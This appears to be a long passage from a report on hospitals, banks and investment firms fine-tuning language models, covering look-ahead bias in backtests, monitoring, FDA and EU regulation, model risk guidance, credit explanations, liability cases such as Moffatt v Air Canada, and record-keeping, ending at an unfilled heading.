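Bridgewater's document sorting is less exposed to this problem because its labels don't depend on later prices. But if the model's training data shows which tariff threats later moved markets, that hindsight could still affect how it sorts old articles.

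### Removing the foreknowledge

The cleanest remedy is to test only on data from after the base model's training cut-off. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, came close to this. They fine-tuned an open-weight model on news and share prices from July 2024 to June 2025, and used data from the second half of 2025 to choose their settings. They set aside the results for January to July 2026 until they had finalised the whole analysis.

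The daily correlation between the model's predictions and share price moves was 0.065 in the last quarter of 2025 but 0.020 in the 2026 test, low enough to be chance. Three commercial models did better at matching price moves between the previous close and the market's opening, with correlations of 0.074 to 0.077, but none predicted the moves after that. The opening price, the first at which a trader could act, already reflected the news. Trading rules that had seemed to work extremely well on the 2025 data also failed.

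Waiting for new data is slow. The 2026 test covered 140 trading days and gave a t-statistic (the average divided by its margin of uncertainty) of 1.7, but researchers usually want about 2. The t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of days, so reaching 2 with the same average correlation would take about 194 trading days, or more than nine months. A fund that changed its base model every six months would never collect enough clean data to confirm a signal this weak.

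Researchers can instead hide names and dates in old news, but models can often still identify the company from the remaining details. Dehkordi and colleagues removed names, people, dates and price moves, then asked each model to pick the company from four in the same industry. The commercial models picked correctly in 62 to 74 per cent of cases, compared with a baseline of 28 per cent. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) points out that hiding details can also remove information the model needs. The same announcement can be worse news for a retailer close to bankruptcy than for a healthy one.

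A third remedy is to use models trained only on text that predates the test data. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, and used them to score about 61,000 headlines. When the previous year's model scored each headline, a score one standard deviation more positive went with a 0.283 per cent higher return the next day. The figure was 0.330 per cent with the 2024 model, which was trained on text from after most of the headlines. The later text therefore inflated the result by about a sixth, but most of the signal remained without it.

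DatedGPT's models have only 1.3 billion weights. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, 2026) describes models with up to 4 billion, and portfolios based on them did nearly as well as those based on unrestricted models. Both families are far smaller than the model Bridgewater fine-tuned. A fund could use them to estimate how much of a past result came from foreknowledge, then run a larger model on new data.

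*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) describes a method that weakens a model's memories of past outcomes while it is answering, without retraining it. Across eleven models, this raised the correlation between rankings on past data and on later data from 0.78 to 0.85. The method helps in choosing between models, but some knowledge of past outcomes may remain.

Training a model on data from after the forecast date doesn't always improve its test score. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, tested models that forecast returns from past returns alone. In 18 of 20 American comparisons, models trained on later data made larger errors than those whose training data stopped before the forecast date. These models weren't trained on articles about what happened, so the result may not apply to language models. But a fund can't correct a contaminated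 test by subtracting a standard amount from the score. It should record the training cut-off separately from the date of the inputs, and rerun the test with a clean model or clean data.

### Monitoring and retesting

Once a model is in use, its errors may take a long time to discover. A hospital waits 30 days to learn whether a patient has returned, and a bank may wait a year to learn whether a borrower has defaulted. In the meantime, the institution can watch the model's output. Suppose the cancer centre's model normally labels 40 per cent of 1,000 monthly reports as progression. Chance alone moves that share by about 1.5 points (one standard deviation), so 42 per cent is unremarkable, but 46 per cent needs an explanation. The cause could be harmless, such as a new clinic for advanced cancer.

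The hospital should also track the model's performance in each department separately. NYUTron's AUROC was about 90 per cent in neurology and 68 per cent in internal medicine. Its average score in July was the second lowest of any month, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because new doctors start then and write their notes differently.

A model can look worse when staff successfully act on its flags, because a flagged patient who gets extra care and stays well looks like a false alarm in the records. A hospital can avoid this by withholding the flags for a small random group of patients, but it can justify doing so only while the benefit of acting on the flags is uncertain. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

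Some changes call for new tests even if the scores still look normal.

| What changes | What can go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | New errors, lost abilities, a later training cut-off | Every test on stored data, the safety tests and a silent trial |
| Record system | Text moves, disappears or changes format | A test on records in the new format, then a short silent trial |
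| Guideline | Old labels become wrong | Labelling of affected cases, training, and tests against the new labels |
| Market or insurer's rules | Old patterns stop predicting outcomes | Tests on the newest data, with tighter limits on use until enough has arrived |

A new base model can also make a fund's test data unreliable. If the model's training data run to 2026, they may include information about the months the fund had kept for testing, so the fund needs a new test period.

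Changing the record system can cause errors that are hard to notice. NYUTron reads only the first 512 tokens of a note. If new software put a page of standard text at the top, the model might never read the patient's history, though a doctor would find the note easy to read.

After a guideline changes, the hospital must correct the test labels as well as the training labels. Otherwise the old model will keep its high score by following the old guideline, and a model that follows the new guideline will seem worse.

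### Who should judge the model?

The specialists who wrote the training labels shouldn't also decide whether the model is good enough, because they would mark their own mistakes as correct.

In the MedSlice study, the same nurse practitioner labelled notes for training and all 50 UCSF notes used in the external test. This kept the labels consistent, but it meant the test partly measured how well the model had learned her idea of where a section begins and ends. When she and a colleague separately labelled 653 notes, their labels overlapped by less than the required 80 per cent on 125 of them. Using the same labeller for training and testing matters little for finding sections, but it could be a serious problem for judging whether a cancer has grown.

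The cancer centre could have two radiologists from outside the labelling group read the test reports without seeing the model's answers, and use the patient's next scan to settle disagreements. These outside readers may not know the centre's conventions and could mark a reasonable local reading as an error. The centre should therefore score the model separately on its agreement with the centre's own department and on its agreement with the outside readers and later scans.

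Someone other than the developers should also hold the test records and log each use of them. If the developers try 20 equally good versions on the same test, and chance moves each score by about one point, the highest score will be almost two points too high on average. A small hospital may have nobody independent enough to hold the records. Two such hospitals could test each other's models, which would also provide external validation.

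## Which rules apply, and who answers for harm?

A hospital that rents a general model is its user, and the maker is responsible for how it built the model. If the hospital changes the model's weights, it makes some of the maker's decisions itself, such as which records to train on, whose labels to trust and how many errors to accept. Several laws then treat the hospital as a maker, but they set different thresholds for doing so.

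| Rules | What makes an institution a maker | Does ordinary fine-tuning count? |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device law | Producing medical software, or significantly changing somebody else's device | Often, unless the decision-support exemption applies |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Making a device, or modifying one so that it becomes a new device | Yes, if the model has a medical purpose |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Using more than a third of the original model's training compute | Almost never |
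| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Putting such a system into service under its own name, or substantially modifying one | Yes, for uses such as credit scoring |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Developing a product, even for its own use, or substantially modifying one | Probably |

Banking supervisors expect a bank to manage the risk of every model it relies on, whether it built the model or bought it.

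### When does the FDA regulate a hospital's software?

In the United States, software intended to help diagnose or treat disease can be a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. The agency revised its interpretation of that exemption in January 2026, in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

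- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives that professional recommendations.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on the software.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the first condition, which would exclude a model that reads scans. The cancer centre's model reads only the radiologists' text, so it should meet this condition.

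The fourth condition, which appears in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is harder for a fine-tuned model to meet. A doctor can check a label of "progression" by reading the report. But if the model recommends a treatment because it has learned its trainers' unstated judgement, there is no obvious basis for the doctor to check. Even if the hospital asks the model to write out its reasons, they may not describe how it reached its answer.

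Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the revised guidance doesn't mention AI specifically, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. Hospitals therefore have to apply general wording to their models without examples that address fine-tuning.

American law has no general exemption for software that a hospital builds for its own patients. The FDA's review before sale is aimed at commercial distribution, and the agency does not seem to have pursued a hospital for fine-tuning a model for internal use. But in 2000 it decided that hospitals that cleaned and reused single-use devices would be regulated like the devices' original manufacturers. In 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule on tests that laboratories develop for their own use. The court regarded those tests as professional services.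 A hospital might argue that its model is part of a professional service too, but the case was not about software.

A hospital that retrains an FDA-cleared product is in a weaker position because it may count as a "remanufacturer". The FDA's regulations define a remanufacturer as anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use, and fine-tuning is meant to change performance.

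The supplier can avoid this problem by getting local training approved in advance. Since 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how each will be made and tested, and how they affect the device's benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The changes can differ from one hospital to another, so a supplier could get approval to retrain its scan-report model on each customer's labels, provided each version passes a predefined test. The plan can't cover turning a model that sorts reports into one that chooses drugs, because the device must keep its intended use.

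### Europe's exemption for devices made in a hospital

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. Article 5(5) exempts devices that a health institution in the EU makes and uses itself from most of the regulation. MDCG's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), written by a group of national regulators, explains the conditions:

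- The institution does not transfer the device to another legal entity.
- It makes and uses the device under a suitable quality management system.
- It justifies in writing why no equivalent device with a CE mark (the sign that a product meets EU rules) can meet its patients' needs well enough.
- It documents the design, manufacture and performance, and gives regulators information on request.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and confirms that it meets the general safety and performance requirements, or explains which it does not meet.
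- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.
- It does not manufacture on an industrial scale.

The group's guidance isn't legally binding, but it covers several situations that arise in fine-tuning. Modifying an existing device to create a new one counts as manufacturing, and so does making a device out of another type of product, such as a general model with no medical purpose. A hospital can't use the exemption for a model built purely to save money. It must also keep checking the market, and should begin moving to an equivalent CE-marked device if one appears that meets the patients' needs. Only CE-marked devices count, so a better general model from OpenAI or Google would not end the exemption unless it had a CE mark for the same purpose.

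The ban on transfers stops a hospital from sending the model's weights to an independent hospital, even free of charge. It may still run the model remotely at several sites if they belong to one legal entity, and it may send the results elsewhere. The guidance doesn't treat a written procedure for making a device as a device, so one hospital could give another its training instructions, and the second could train its own model on its own records. This is a lawful way around the ban, but it repeats the work and is little use to a small hospital without enough labels.

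These rules may soon change. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed letting hospitals transfer in-house devices to each other in justified cases, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision*. In the version for diagnostic tests that LabMed reproduces, both hospitals would have to keep the device traceable, and the recipient would report incidents to the hospital that made it. The proposal would also let manufacturers agree plans for future changes with notified bodies, as Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes. The existing conditions still apply, since the European Parliament is due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

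Britain's regulations exempt in-house diagnostic tests, but MHRA's *General information on the Health Institution Exemption* notes that they do not exempt other devices, including software. A British hospital should ask the regulator about its model instead of assuming it can follow the European conditions.

### Does fine-tuning create a new general-purpose model?

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy, among other duties. If every hospital that fine-tuned Llama counted as a provider, each would have these duties for a model that Meta had largely built.

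The European Commission's guidelines avoid this by setting a threshold. A fine-tuner becomes a provider only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute (the number of calculations) used to train the original model, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, the fine-tuner's duties cover only the modification and the new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

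A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of calculations, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. Meta trained the 33B version of Llama, one of the models behind Woollie, on about 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 33 billion × 1.4 trillion = 2.8 × 10²³ calculations, and a third of that is 9.2 × 10²².

Memorial Sloan Kettering trained Woollie on about 31,000 of its own impressions. If each had 200 tokens and training went through them three times, that stage took about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ calculations, or 1/25,000 of the threshold. A hospital would have to train on about 467 billion tokens to reach the threshold by full fine-tuning. Twenty years of NYU Langone's clinical notes contain 80 billion tokens, so training would have to go through all of them almost six times.

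Some developers don't publish how much compute they used to train their models. If the fine-tuner can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ calculations for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. Fine-tuning a model with 33 billion weights would reach the lower threshold at about 168 billion tokens, still twice the size of NYU Langone's archive.

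Training a model from scratch doesn't necessarily trigger the duties on general-purpose models either. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. The 1-billion-weight version of Lang1 took about 1.9 × 10²¹, around 2 per cent of that. A bank or hospital that exceeded the threshold could not avoid the duties simply by keeping the model in-house, because internal use that is essential to a service for the public can count as placing the model on the market.

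### High-risk uses and the postponed dates

The AI Act regulates high-risk uses separately, regardless of how much compute went into training. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document the system, keep logs, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. An institution that develops a high-risk system and puts it into service under its own name is both its provider and its user. An institution that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version.

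A medical AI system is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, that a notified body must assess. In-house devices don't need that assessment, so MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025) lists them as not meeting this condition. As a result, a company that sells a hospital a model for choosing cancer treatments faces the high-risk rules, but a hospital that trains the same model for itself may not, even though it probably has less experience making medical software.

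The Act also lists uses that are high-risk no matter who builds the system. They include assessing whether individuals are creditworthy (except to detect fraud), pricing life and health insurance, and sorting emergency patients by urgency. A European bank with a model like Revolut's or Nubank's for consumer credit would be a provider of a high-risk system. A hospital that used one of Zhang and colleagues' models to assign urgency levels in its emergency department would most likely be one too, even if it met the in-house conditions. Bridgewater's sorting of news articles isn't on the list. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on classifying borderline systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

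These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them that July because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. A system in service before the date that applies to it can continue without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. The amendment gives no numerical test for a significant change. Monthly retraining by the same method probably doesn't count as one, but moving to a new base model probably does, so banks that switch to better models would lose the grace period first.

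The device reform might later move medical devices out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules and into a part of the Act under which sector laws apply instead (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026, *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*). In the meantime, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the Act's duties it will limit where existing product laws protect people equally well.

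### Model risk management at banks

Banks have managed models formally for longer than hospitals have. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It made model risk management standard practice, in which a bank lists and documents its models, has independent reviewers challenge them, and monitors them in use.

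The American agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps most of these practices but is looser in three respects. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) because both are new and changing fast.

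It is unclear how this exclusion applies to a language model that a bank has fine-tuned to output only a risk score. The guidance covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it seems to cover a transaction model such as nuFormer, which estimates the chance of default. A version of Qwen that writes out its reasoning before it classifies a document looks generative. But the same open-weight model can do either job, and the guidance includes no test for distinguishing the two. A cautious bank would classify models by use and treat any model that affects lending as covered.

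The guidance is more helpful on models that rely heavily on expert judgement. It recommends comparing their output with real outcomes to see whether that judgement was good. A bank that trained a model on its loan officers' approvals would therefore have to compare the model's output with actual defaults. The agencies also want banks to consider risks that several models share because they rely on the same data or methods, which is a reason to record which models come from the same base model.

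Despite the exclusion, banks must apply suitable controls to generative AI, and supervisors can act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans for a formal request for information on banks' use of AI. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reports that regulators have also been questioning banks privately about their use of AI but have not yet prescribed what they should do.

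In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has been in effect since May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The American guidance defines a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, but SS1/23 also covers models whose output is qualitative, such as a label on a document. A British bank that copied Bridgewater's system would therefore find it hard to argue that the system wasn't a model. The statement's five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the remaining risk. A named senior manager must take responsibility for the whole framework.

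In August 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks that their boards and senior managers remain accountable for decisions that generative AI makes or influences. It also said banks should keep a person involved in early uses that affect customers and, where practicable, let customers opt out or ask for a human review. This guidance is easier to apply to a fine-tuned model than the American guidance because it doesn't depend on how the bank classifies the technology.

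Bridgewater is not a bank, so none of these statements governs it. As an investment adviser it has duties to its clients instead.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires an American lender that refuses an application to tell the applicant the specific main reasons, or how to obtain them. The lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

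If loan officers refused applicants only because their accounts made them uneasy, there may be no better reason than that for the refusals of a model trained on those decisions. The bank can measure which inputs lowered the score, for example by removing groups of payments and scoring the applicant again. This might show that payments between March and August mattered most, but that isn't yet a reason the applicant can understand or dispute. To solve this, the bank could have a simpler model make the final decision from a few stated factors, including one supplied by the language model. This would reduce accuracy somewhat, and the language model's factor would need its own explanation.

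The Act also forbids lenders to discriminate by characteristics such as race and sex. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers neutral rules that harm one group more than others, and the federal consumer finance agency proposed in 2025 to remove claims about such rules from Regulation B. State law can still cover them. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for unequal effects, had trained them on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions, and had sent some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal. The settlement left these allegations unproven in court, but the second also describes a bank that fine-tunes a model on its officers' judgement without checking it.

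In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of an Austrian customer who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how the company doing the check had used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. The EU's new consumer credit rules, which apply from 20 November 2026, also let applicants request a clear explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically.

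### Acting in the client's interest

An American investment adviser owes clients duties of care and loyalty, so it must understand their circumstances and not put its own interests first. Brokers have a similar duty when they recommend investments to ordinary customers. Under EU rules, an adviser must check that a recommendation suits the client's knowledge, finances and aims, and explain in writing why it does. The European Securities and Markets Authority confirmed in 2024 that firms stay responsible for these decisions when they use AI.

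These duties concern the reasons for advice as well as the result, and fine-tuning a model can make those reasons hard to see. In 2022, three subsidiaries of Charles Schwab paid $187 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about an automated advice service. The service put part of each client's money into cash, on which Schwab earned interest. According to the SEC, Schwab told clients that it had chosen the amounts to get the best returns, while its own figures showed that the cash would reduce their returns in most market conditions. Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings.

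The SEC could compare Schwab's written policy with its statements to clients. But if a model had learned such a policy from advisers influenced by commissions, no document would state it. The firm would still have to disclose and manage the conflict, so it would have to test the model for conflicts of interest.

### One wrong cancer recommendation

Suppose the cancer centre extends its model to recommend treatment after each scan. A report describes a liver tumour as "slightly more conspicuous". The model classifies the cancer as stable and recommends continuing the same drug, and the oncologist agrees. Three months later, surgeons can no longer remove the tumour.

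The patient's first claim is for negligence. She must show that somebody owed her a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused the harm. The oncologist is liable if a competent oncologist would have read the report and ordered another scan. Using the model doesn't lower that standard. The centre is normally liable for its employee's negligence, and it can also be negligent itself, for example if it knew that the model misread this phrase and released the model anyway.

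In cancer cases, the hardest part is often proving that the error caused the harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor in England had negligently dismissed a lump that was cancer. The delay cut the patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42 to 25 per cent. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two, because he would probably not have survived that long anyway. Some American states do compensate patients for a lost chance, so whether a hospital owes damages for a model's error could depend on where the hospital is.

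No court seems to have decided a case about a hospital's own fine-tuned model, but researchers have tested how people assign blame. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system advised a doctor and the patient came to harm. When the system had recommended standard treatment, people judged the doctor less harshly for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual treatment, they did not judge the doctor less harshly for rejecting the advice than for following it.

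In another experiment, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had found the abnormality. Telling them how often the system raised false alarms weakened this effect.

These were short written stories rather than trials with lawyers and expert witnesses, but the results suggest that a doctor who overrides the model and is wrong will look worse than one who never had a model. That gives doctors a reason to follow the model even when they doubt it, which defeats the purpose of having them check it. A model trained by the hospital's own specialists could increase the pressure to follow it, because its advice may look like the hospital's official standard.

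The patient could also sue the base model's maker or the company that supplied the surrounding software. If that software had cut off the last paragraph of the report, where the radiologist advised another scan, the supplier would be an obvious defendant. The maker of an open-weight model would be harder to sue, because the patient would have to show that the fault was already in the base model, and the maker would reply that it never offered the model for choosing cancer drugs.

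### Contracts between the companies

Contracts between the institution and its suppliers decide who finally pays for harm. Open-weight licences commonly provide the model "as is", with no promise that it works. Commercial suppliers usually cap their liability, often at about what the customer paid over a set period, and may exclude faults caused by the customer's changes. Under such a cap, a hospital that paid $20,000 for a fine-tuning service might recover no more than that towards a claim worth millions.

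A hospital's contract with its model supplier doesn't bind a patient who never agreed to it, so she can still sue the hospital for the full amount of her loss. Before fine-tuning a model, a hospital should negotiate who pays for a fault in the base model, who must report faults found later, and how long the supplier will keep old versions for investigation.

Insurance may not cover the harm. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT which found that lawsuits over generative AI in the United States grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, and that standard policies leave significant gaps. The growth started from a low base, since there was very little generative AI to sue over before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. A hospital should still ask whether its malpractice policy covers software it made.

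### The EU's new product liability rules

In the EU, an injured patient may not have to prove negligence. The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. A new version, which applies to products that enter the market or service after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI, and its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

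Two earlier rulings by the Court of Justice show that a hospital's liability can depend on whether it made the product. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital flushed a donated kidney with a fluid that ruined it. The fluid was made in the laboratory of another hospital run by the same public authority. The court held that the product liability rules could apply even though the fluid never left the health service and the patient paid nothing. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a faulty heated mattress burned a boy during surgery in France. The court held that the hospital was not liable as a producer under the directive because it had only used the mattress, although it could still be liable under French law.

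A hospital that rents a model is more like the hospital in the mattress case, and one that trains its own is more like the hospital in the fluid case. Neither case involved software, and courts may still disagree about when a publicly funded hospital's internal model counts as being in commercial use.

The new directive also makes a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control liable as a manufacturer. If product safety law has no test of its own, a modification is substantial when it meets both of these conditions:

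1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Fine-tuning a general model to choose cancer treatments would probably meet both, but training a cleared medical product on more labels, within limits its maker planned for, probably would not.

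The base model's maker can still be liable for a defective component. But if volunteers released the model free of charge and outside commercial activity, the directive does not apply to them, and a hospital that builds a product on it is solely liable for the product's defects. It is unclear whether that exception would cover a company such as Meta or Alibaba, which gives models away but benefits commercially. A hospital that modifies a product can defend itself by showing that the defect lay in a part it hadn't changed. That is difficult after fine-tuning, which may have altered every weight.

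Under the directive, a court can order the hospital to disclose relevant records, and if the hospital fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that her claim is likely. If several makers are liable, the patient can claim full compensation from any one of them.

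The hospital might argue that a wrong recommendation is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice rejected a claim on similar grounds against an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. But unlike a newspaper column, the model processes a particular patient's report, so a court could well treat its error as a defect in software.

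### One unsuitable investment

Suppose an investment firm fine-tunes a model on its advisers' past recommendations. The model suggests a property fund for a retired teacher who will need her savings in two years. The fund pays the firm a high commission and doesn't let investors withdraw for five years. An adviser approves the suggestion, and the teacher has to sell her stake at a 30 per cent loss.

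The teacher's claim is mainly against the firm. The recommendation didn't suit her, and the firm owed her advice that did. She doesn't need to show how the model works, because the mismatch is plain from her file and the fund's terms. The regulator can also punish the firm, and the adviser if he approved the suggestion without reading it.

The Product Liability Directive won't help her, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. She would also struggle to sue the model's maker or the software supplier, with whom she has no contract. The firm might recover something from a supplier, but the firm's own training data caused this mistake.

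| Who | Wrong cancer recommendation | Unsuitable investment |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician or adviser | Liable if a competent colleague would have caught the error | Liable if nobody checked the advice against the client's needs |
| Institution | Liable for its staff and its own carelessness, and in the EU perhaps as a manufacturer | Liable to the client, and answerable to the regulator |
| Base model's maker | Possibly liable in the EU for a defective component | Seldom liable to the client |
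| Software supplier | Liable if its software was faulty | Usually answers only to the firm, under their contract |

A firm can't avoid liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

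A harder legal question is what an institution "knows" when its software acts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that a program had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange. The majority decided whether the trader had known such prices were a mistake by looking at what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the program. That made sense because the program followed fixed rules he had written. Nobody writes the rules in a fine-tuned model, so a court might instead ask what the people who chose the labels knew, or what the people who released the model had learned from tests.

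### Records that make responsibility traceable

To assign blame for the cancer recommendation, somebody has to find out whether the fault lay in the base model, the labels, the software or the oncologist's decision. An institution can find this out only if it has kept two sets of records.

The first describes each version of the model. It should include the base model, the sources of the training data, each label and who chose it, the training settings, the test results, and who approved the release and when. The institution should also keep the weights, because retraining on the same data with the same settings can produce a model that behaves differently. LoRA adapters are small, so keeping every version takes little storage. Running the patient's report through the base model and each later version could then show when the error first appeared.

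The second describes each use and should hold the exact text the model received, any retrieved documents, the model version, the output, what appeared on the doctor's screen, and whether she followed or overrode the recommendation. If the radiologist's last paragraph is missing from the text the model received, the fault is in the software. If the paragraph is there and earlier versions handled it correctly, the latest training is the likely cause.

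The legal periods for keeping records or bringing claims differ greatly.

| Rule | Period |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logs of high-risk systems | At least 6 months |
| US Regulation B, consumer credit applications | 25 months after the lender notifies the applicant |
| US investment advisers, most required records | 5 years |
| EU AI Act, technical documents for high-risk systems | 10 years |
| EU Product Liability Directive, claims | Usually up to 10 years after release or substantial modification, and up to 25 for injuries that are slow to appear |

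A European hospital that deleted its logs after six months could meet the AI Act's minimum but be unable to defend itself in court, because a cancer can take years to return. Keeping the logs longer means storing more patient data, which needs its own justification and protection.

If a hospital requires doctors to write an explanation only when they override the model, agreeing with it is quicker. The hospital could instead have doctors record their own opinion before they see the model's output, at least for a random sample of cases. The records would then show how often doctors changed their opinions after seeing the output, and whether those changes were correct.

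## Who gains and who loses when expertise is built into a model?

A hospital or bank that is responsible for its model's mistakes also hopes to keep the benefit of what its specialists taught the model. Part of that benefit may go to others, including the model's supplier and competitors who rent the same model.

### Nadella's case for owning the weights

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues that companies are giving their expertise away. At Davos in January 2026, he said that a firm has "no sovereignty" if it can't put its tacit knowledge into the weights of a model it controls. He said such a firm is "leaking enterprise value" to a company that makes models, according to Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026).

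He developed the point that July in an essay, "The Reverse Information Paradox", which PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* quotes at length. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow had described a problem for anyone who sells information: buyers can't judge it until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay. Nadella thinks AI reverses the risk. The customer pays for a model and then has to reveal private knowledge to make it useful, so it pays twice. His argument runs roughly as follows:

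1. A firm's advantage over its competitors lies largely in its staff's tacit knowledge.
2. To get good work from a closed model, staff must reveal some of that knowledge in their prompts and especially in their corrections.
3. The supplier can learn from what they reveal and sell the improved model to everyone.
4. A firm can prevent this only by controlling the place where the learning accumulates, including the weights.
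5. So a firm without that control gives its advantage away.

Bridgewater's results support the claim about corrections, because a model learned things from its investors' labels that it had not learned from their written instructions. Michael Feldstein, who writes the education blog e-Literate, is more cautious. He finds AI good at spotting patterns of thought buried in old documents and emails, but calls it only "loosely plausible" that AI can identify know-how people can't express.

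The claim that suppliers learn from customers is the weakest. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid the company to train models on anything business customers send or receive. The ban covers corrections that an analyst types into a conversation, which is the material that worries Nadella most. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* promises the same by default. No public evidence shows that either company has broken these promises, and Nadella's essay doesn't try to measure how much knowledge suppliers absorb.

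The promises have limits. Anthropic may use any feedback customers choose to give about the service, so a bank should tell staff not to put deal details in a complaint form. Anthropic can also change its terms on 30 days' notice, but not retroactively.

Suppliers may also store data without training on it. In 2026 Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of business customers' data for its strongest models, to detect attacks spread over several requests. OpenAI responded by testing a system that looks for such patterns without keeping the data itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic has since said it will soften its rule.

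Nadella's own remarks weaken the claim that a firm must control the weights. In June 2026 he said a firm's private tests may be the most important intellectual property it creates (Stratechery, *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*). He also thinks a company should be able to replace a general model without losing the "company veteran" expertise built up around it (Waters, 2026, *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem, Not Just the Model*). That seems right, since labels and test cases remain useful after the model is replaced.

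### What Microsoft stands to gain

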